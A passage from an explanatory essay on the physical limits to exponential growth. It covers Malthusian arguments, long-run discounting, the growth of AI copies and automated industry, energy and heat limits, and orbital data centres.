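Murphy himself conceded a similar point after a dinner conversation with an economist, which he reconstructed in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*. The economist argued that chefs would keep inventing better desserts from the same ingredients. Murphy came to agree that such improvements are a form of economic growth and might continue for thousands of years, but he doubted that they could add 2% a year. Thermodynamics therefore limits the growth of energy use, but to conclude that all economic growth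 must end, we again have to judge how much better life can become.

### Would incomes fall to subsistence?

In *Future Fertility*, Hanson argued that some people inherit a stronger tendency to have children, through genes or culture. If enough people are free to choose how many to have, a substantial part of the population will eventually tend to double at least once a century. He concluded that once growth slows and output doubles less often than that, income per person must fall until people can no longer afford more children.

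The fall would be quick by the standards of the spatial argument. Starting from Hanson's average of twenty times subsistence, a population that doubled every century would reach subsistence in about 430 years if output stayed constant. It would take about 650 years if output grew as t³ and the fall began a thousand years into the expansion.

This conclusion depends less on the premise about value than Hanson implies. Staying alive takes matter and energy, so the original proof already shows that only a limited number of people can live at subsistence. If nothing else holds down births, the population will grow until each person has only the minimum of both, however much enjoyment people can get from that minimum.

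In another post on Econlib, Caplan agreed with Hanson about flesh-and-blood lives, but argued that the eventual end of growth does not show that more people would make anyone poorer now. He added that parents can protect their own descendants by having fewer children and leaving them land or shares. Those descendants would become an ever smaller minority, but they need not die out. One of his readers doubted that the majority would let this minority keep such a large share of the wealth.

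Caplan's third qualification is that "subsistence" might mean that children are so expensive that the average person can afford only enough to replace the population. People could still have excellent art, science and entertainment, and anyone who gave up having a child could enjoy a great deal more. On this view, people would be poor mainly because they preferred children to other things.

The assumption about inheritance is the most disputed step. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson cites a 2019 study that projected world fertility with and without inherited differences. With them, fertility began to rise around 2060 and reached 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without them. But Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues show in *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that inheritance does not guarantee growth.

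Suppose, for example, that couples from large families have three children, all other couples have 1.5, and 60% of the children from large families have large families themselves. Every 100 people in the large-family group then have 150 children, of whom only 90 stay in the group. The group shrinks, and so does everyone else, even though children take after their parents.

Over thousands of years, though, the groups that grow would be those whose children keep their customs most reliably. Hanson's argument requires only one such group to persist. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), on the blog Unenumerated, mentions the possible obstacle that culture might keep changing fast enough to overcome each new genetic adaptation. It also gives the rebuttal that ideas compete and multiply too, so they might run into their own limits.

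*Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists other ways incomes might stay high. A world government could limit births, or strong defences could let individual nations limit their own populations and keep others out. One commenter on the post compared society to a body. Most cells could keep dividing until they ran out of food, but they receive signals to stop, and the immune system kills most of those that don't respond.

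Hanson answered that his prediction was mainly about median income, the income of the person in the middle. A few protected nations could stay rich while most of the world's people lived at subsistence. The average could also stay high if a few people owned most of the wealth.

His conclusion therefore holds as a conditional claim that if some groups keep multiplying wherever they have the means to, and nobody restrains them, most people will eventually live near subsistence. Limited space eventually forces a choice between restraint and living near subsistence, but it doesn't imply that people will fail to restrain themselves.

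### Discounting the distant future

Governments and investors usually value a benefit less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a million dollars in 500 years is worth about $50 today. One justification is that $50 invested at 2% would grow to a million dollars by then. Sandberg and Manheim point out that this reasoning fails over very long periods, because no investment can earn 2% indefinitely. Other reasons for discounting, such as the risk that nobody will be alive to benefit, do not depend on growth, so the limit does not affect them.

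Wealth that grows as the cube of time has a growth rate of only 3/t. An investment made in the year 100,000 would earn about 3% in total over the next thousand years. The discount rate that matches such returns must therefore fall towards zero.

The limit matters a great deal for choices between two distant dates, but much less for choices between a distant date and the present. Suppose that returns stay at 2% for 4,000 years and then drop to zero. A benefit 100,000 years from now then counts as much as the same benefit 4,000 years from now. But both count less than 10⁻³⁴ times as much as the same benefit today, because the discounting for the first 4,000 years still applies.

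A standard formula in economics, named after Frank Ramsey, gives another reason for falling rates:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ covers impatience and the risk of extinction. If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 2.5%, and it falls to 0.5% when growth ends. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) derives a declining discount rate like this by applying Verhulst's reasoning about population to consumption.

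Hanson's prediction would lower the discount rate further. If output stayed constant while the population doubled every century, income per person would fall by about 0.7% a year. With the same δ and η, the discount rate would be about −0.2%, so a benefit to those poorer descendants would count for more than the same benefit today.

Uncertainty lowers long-term discount rates much sooner than the speed of light does. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Over 200 years, the higher rate makes a benefit almost worthless, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the 1% case. The average of the two values corresponds to a rate of about 1.35%, well below the average rate of 3%. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (2013) applied a model of fluctuating interest rates to 14 countries. In the nine that remained after five unstable ones were excluded, the long-run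 rate averaged about 2%, not far above the 1.4% that the economist Nicholas Stern had used to argue for early action on climate change. That debate concerns the next few centuries, and the spatial limit adds nothing to it. Sandberg and Manheim say their argument applies to longer timescales than most long-term policy covers.

### A short era of growth

Karnofsky used the limit mainly to show how unusual the present is. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only a couple of centuries. If such growth can last for at most about 82 more centuries, the present century should be among the 80 or so fastest-growing in history. He writes that the era could end because growth fades, a catastrophe destroys much of the economy, or growth speeds up and reaches the limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach his limit of several world economies per atom within about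 250 years.

Doubts about the ceiling on value do little to weaken the claim that the era is brief. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If growth continued at 2% for that long, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce as much value as 10²⁵⁰⁰ of today's world economies. As Karnofsky notes, periods of decline could make room for more centuries of growth, because the limit applies to the size of the economy and not to how many years it grows. A civilisation that kept collapsing and recovering could therefore have any number of fast-growing centuries.

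The limit is much less informative about this particular century, because growth could end in 50 years or in 5,000 and the argument gives no reason to prefer either date. Sandberg and Manheim connect the change from exponential to polynomial growth with the "hinge of history", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for a period that decides the course of the future. They argue that such a change must come at some point, but admit that it need not come soon. They also admit that people might still be able to change course afterwards, so the change in growth rate is not necessarily a turning point in anything else.

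Growth could easily change for other reasons first. In *Past and future of economic growth paper*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky summarises a model in which innovation depends on the number of researchers. Innovation and living standards must eventually stop rising if the population stops growing, though growth could accelerate instead if machines can take over enough of the research.

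## What the limit means for AI and automated industry

Computer programs can seem exempt from the spatial argument. Copying one takes seconds and needs no new land, so a population of AI systems might seem able to double as often as anyone liked. But a copy in storage does no work. To run, it needs chips, and the chips need electricity and cooling. If all the available computers can perform C operations a second, and each running copy needs a of them, the number of copies that can run at once is

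N = C/a

Starting more copies than this only slows them all down. Even copies that share chips each need some memory of their own.

Software, unlike people and probes, can travel at the speed of light as a radio or laser signal. But it can run only where a computer already exists to receive it. The first machines to reach a new star have to fly there, so settlement still spreads only as fast as hardware can travel.

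### Better algorithms and more chips

The number of running copies can grow because C rises or because a falls. Better algorithms reduce a without using more space. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that algorithmic efficiency in training has been improving about threefold a year, while the computing capacity used for running AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The table is based on the assumption that the efficiency of running models also improves threefold a year.

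| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| More computing capacity | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 8 months |
| Both together | 7.5 | 4 months |

On these figures, slightly more than half of the growth in the number of copies needs no new hardware. Some of the growth in computing capacity also comes from faster chips rather than more chips, though physics limits how much a kilogram of matter can compute.

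Algorithms could keep improving for a while after hardware stopped growing. In one of Forethought's scenarios, training runs stop getting bigger for lack of power, but algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold in a decade. In a faster scenario, AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and efficiency rises a billionfold in ten years. Both figures are guesses about a decade of research, and nobody knows how large the gains could eventually become.

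Efficiency gains from better algorithms must end somewhere if each copy of an AI is to keep the same abilities, because any program that does a given job has to carry out some minimum number of steps and remember some minimum number of bits. A billionfold gain is equivalent to about 30 doublings of hardware, so if hardware doubled every year, it would be worth about 30 extra years of growth. Once the computation and memory needed per copy reach their minimum, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does.

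Developers can also use better algorithms to make each copy more capable rather than to reduce the resources it needs. The spatial argument does not determine how much that could be worth, which is the previous section's question about value per unit of matter.

### Factories that build factories

Robots are multiplying more slowly than AI models. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but from only about 16,000 in 2025. Suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, can currently make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit in two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand.

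People still staff the factories that make these robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asked how fast industry could grow if AI could do all the work that people do, assuming no other new technology. Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

His method starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. A table might show how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs.

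If a group of factories and robots could make its own replacement parts and a complete copy of itself every year, it would double every year. A real economy has hundreds of products, and an industry cannot expand for long unless its suppliers expand too. John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

Binder applied this method to 2017 US data for 402 industries and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Making the robots and computer chips ten times more expensive would not change the growth rate much, because they account for only a small part of total output.

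Today's economy grows far more slowly because a second set of factories would have no workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In an automated economy, factories could also make robot workers. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if owners reinvested only half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

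The first doublings would be slower because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again.

The tables are good evidence about what factories need. But the yearly doubling depends on AI being able to run every factory, mine and building site, and the tables cannot show when that will happen. They also describe industry at its present size. Binder acknowledges that his estimate leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out, but he expects even large cost increases to have little effect because mining makes up only about 1% of output. On the other hand, production methods designed for robots could be faster than those of 2017.

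Forethought suggests that growth could be much faster, with output eventually doubling every few months. It takes the speed at which living things copy themselves as evidence that the doubling time might fall to weeks or days. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They divide the process into three phases: AI systems first direct human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom.

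The evidence for weekly doubling is weaker than the evidence for yearly doubling. Bacteria show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they do not build power stations or chip factories, and no one has built an artificial replicator that does what bacteria do.

Earth has plenty of energy for several doublings. According to Forethought, human energy use is equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Collecting the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would allow energy use to grow a hundredfold, a little under seven doublings. Solar collectors in space could supply more than a billion times that amount.

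Getting rid of heat may be the harder problem on Earth. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, considers it the planet's hardest physical limit to engineer around and expects it eventually to push industry into space.

### Nachtrieb and Smith's five limits

In 1964, Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale on which a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star. He calculated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year.

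Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, repeated this calculation with a growth rate of 15% a year. They took the rate from the recent growth of data centres. If demand starts at D₀ and grows at rate r, it reaches a level L at time

t = ln(L/D₀)/r

They call the logarithm k, so each limit arrives at time k/r. They take D₀ to be the world's present energy use, 633 exajoules a year, or an average power of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). The table gives their results for two growth rates. The values of k are for 15%.

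| Limit | k | Reached at 15% a year | Reached at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight that strikes the Earth | 9.1 | 61 years | 910 years |
| Waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 100°C | 10.0 | 67 years | 1,000 years |
| Non-renewable fuels run out | 22.0 | 147 years | 1,930 years |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 204 years | 3,060 years |
| The border would have to move at light speed | 35.5 | 237 years | 4,360 years |

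The first three limits depend on which energy source people use. An economy powered only by sunlight collected on Earth would have to stop growing after 61 years. Nuclear fusion could keep it growing past that point, but six years later the added heat would make Earth's surface hot enough to boil water.

The fuel limit needs a slightly different formula, because a stock of fuel runs out when total consumption since the start, rather than consumption in one year, reaches a certain amount. Total consumption by time t is

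Q(t) = (D₀/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

Nearly all the fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, which fusion reactors might one day burn. The deuterium would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only 147 years if use grew by 15% a year. Known resources of coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 1,000 years at today's rate and 34 years at 15% growth.

The last limit is the light cage, applied to stars instead of people. At 15% growth, the cage has a radius of 20 light years. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that the civilisation uses all the starlight within its border, and that demand grows until the border reaches the cage. Demand reaches this limit only 33 years after it reaches the Sun's output. Their discussion rounds k up to 50, which would put the limit at 333 years, but their table gives k as 35.5.

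The algebra is sound, but the dates depend on extending a five-year trend for more than two centuries. Data centres' electricity demand grew by about 15% a year over those five years, and Nachtrieb and Smith apply that rate from the start to all the energy the world uses. By their figures, though, AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is less than 0.3% of its energy. If only that part grew by 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, and each date in the table would be about 40 years later.

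The heat would also become dangerous long before the surface reached 100°C. After about 47 years of 15% growth, warming would reach 12°C, which Mullan and Haqq-Misra took as the limit of human endurance. Nachtrieb and Smith leave out the greenhouse effect, which would bring the surface to 100°C about five years sooner.

Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth before it reached any of these limits, including higher energy prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. Their equations include none of these, because the growth rate is an assumption. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step", and Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved there. This is a reason to be cautious about their choice of 15% for the growth rate, but not about the formulas.

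### One doubling a year

Binder's yearly doubling is much faster than 15% growth. If an automated economy started with today's energy use of 20 terawatts and doubled it every year, it would match the power of the sunlight striking the Earth, about 8,700 times as much, in about 13 years. It would match the Sun's whole output, about 19 trillion times today's use, in about 44 years.

The table shows how the dates change with the doubling time. World energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 32 years.

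| Doubling time | Time until demand equals the sunlight striking the Earth | Time until demand equals the Sun's output | Radius of light cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3 months | 10 months | 0.08 light years |
| One year | 13 years | 44 years | 4.3 light years |
| Two years | 26 years | 88 years | 8.7 light years |
| 32 years | 420 years | 1,430 years | 140 light years |

With yearly doubling, the light cage reaches only about as far as the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. The economy would use all the Sun's power in year 44 and need twice as much in year 45. Alpha Centauri's stars, which together are about twice as bright as the Sun, could supply that, but machines that left when the Sun's power ran short would take more than four years to get there even at light speed. By then the economy would need at least 16 times the Sun's output. Growth this fast could therefore hardly stay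 exponential once it had to spread to other stars.

Sending machines ahead would help a little. Suppose they left at light speed in year 0, and each cubic light year contains 0.004 stars as bright as the Sun. If the economy could use the full output of every star the machines had reached, yearly doubling could continue until about year 56.

A civilisation could use more energy than the Sun puts out by burning fuel faster than stars do, for example by fusing the hydrogen in Jupiter. But even in the most extreme case, where it converted the entire mass of every star within reach into energy, yearly doubling would have to end after about 101 years.

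Slower travel would restrict growth inside the Solar System too. If the machines flew at 30 kilometres a second and doubled every year, the same formula would give a cage slightly smaller than Neptune's orbit. If they doubled every week, its radius would be only about half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Machines that doubled weekly could therefore grow exponentially until they filled a factory site, and perhaps a planet, but they would need much faster ships to keep up that pace as they spread between planets.

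Heat would limit growth on Earth even earlier. If the new energy came from fusion, about ten doublings would warm the planet by 12°C. Collecting sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway would add much less heat, but 13 doublings would use all of that sunlight. An economy that doubled every year would therefore have to put most of its industry in space within little more than a decade.

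### Computers in orbit

Companies have begun putting computers in space on a tiny scale. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, an AI chip, according to Scientific American. Google aims to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 as part of Project Suncatcher, Quartz (2026) reported.

SpaceX has by far the largest plans. It called its proposed system of up to a million satellites the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC, the US communications regulator, approved the system on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half of them by 2038 and all of them by 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

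Days later, the chipmaker Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it and SpaceX had redesigned for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The system, called Kyber Galaxy, holds 72 AI chips. Its launch is planned for 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*).

The main attraction of space is sunlight. In a suitable orbit, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The main obstacle is the cost of launching. The assessment compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

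| Where the computers are | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| In orbit, at $250 per kilogram launched | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, at $100 per kilogram, with lighter equipment | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, at $50 per kilogram, with much lighter equipment | $30.3 billion |

Launching currently costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought expects the price to fall far enough only if SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket many times. Broken chips add to the cost because nobody can replace them in orbit. The assessment assumes failures would remove about 9% of computing capacity each year.

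Cooling is less of an obstacle in space than people often suppose. There is no air to carry heat away, but a warm panel radiates it. An ideal panel at 27°C, radiating from both sides, sheds about 900 watts per square metre. One gigawatt of computers would need about 1.1 square kilometres of these panels, compared with about three square kilometres of solar panels to power them, if those turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Forethought estimates that cooling equipment would make up only 2 to 5% of the total cost, though nobody has used the required kind of radiator on that scale.

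In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) is more sceptical and expects at most a pilot fleet. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually, but Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. He also reports that computing in orbit would cost about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground, according to four independent cost models. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that had asked the FCC to reject the plan. But SpaceX itself has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

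The disagreement is partly about timing. Forethought also expects orbital computing to remain negligible before 2030 but thinks it could take a large share of new capacity in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, 1,095 launches in 2031 carry about four gigawatts. At the same capacity per launch, the 145 launches in Canales's count would carry about half a gigawatt a year, and 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 launches.

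Even if SpaceX succeeded completely, it would be a long way from Type II. If it launched 100 gigawatts a year and each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 500 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the world's present energy use. The fleet would have to double another 49 times to match the Sun's output.

Low Earth orbits are too close to the planet to provide that growth. The FCC's licence allows altitudes up to 1,002 kilometres. A complete shell of solar panels at that height would intercept only about a third more sunlight than the Earth does, less than half a doubling, and would leave the ground in darkness. Capturing much more sunlight would require collectors in orbit around the Sun. Orbital data centres could relieve shortages of land, electricity and cooling on the ground, but they would raise the limit on growth very little unless they spread far beyond the Earth.

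### What follows for an AI boom

Exponential growth must end, but the limit leaves room for so many doublings that it does not rule out explosive growth in AI. World energy use rose about 3.6-fold between 1964 and 2024, which is less than two doublings. Another 13 doublings would bring it to the level of the sunlight striking the Earth. The speed of light would not prevent the number of AI systems from doubling ten times in ten years, which would make it a thousand times larger.

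Anyone who doubts that growth will be so fast needs to point to a nearer obstacle, such as a continuing need for people to do some tasks. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. That is only a little more than four doublings, so his argument for longer growth also requires AI to take over the remaining tasks in time, which he thinks it probably would.

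Governments could also restrict automation. Binder expects rules to slow it but doubts that they could stop it, since any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the others. This is a political judgement. Physics permits 44 doublings, but that has no bearing on whether countries could agree on limits, and it doesn't make it likely that all 44 will happen.

Rapid growth on Earth does not imply that AI would expand exponentially through the galaxy. A more intelligent AI might design faster probes and make better use of each star, but its probes could not travel faster than light. Once its border moved at nearly light speed, the number of stars it could use would grow at most as the cube of time, and crowding would probably slow its growth before then.

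Machines could still fill the galaxy, but far more slowly than they spread during the initial boom. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's output in 44 years. Reaching the whole galaxy's output would take only about 35 more doublings, but light needs up to 100,000 years to cross the disc, so these doublings would take almost 3,000 years each on average.

The end of exponential growth would also change how much a head start matters. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The leader keeps that advantage as long as both sides keep doubling. If two civilisations instead expanded at light speed from separate places, each with all the room it needed, the one that started two years earlier would have only 0.6% more space after 1,000 years. But rivals who started from the same planet would compete for the same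 stars, and a small lead could still decide who reached each one first.
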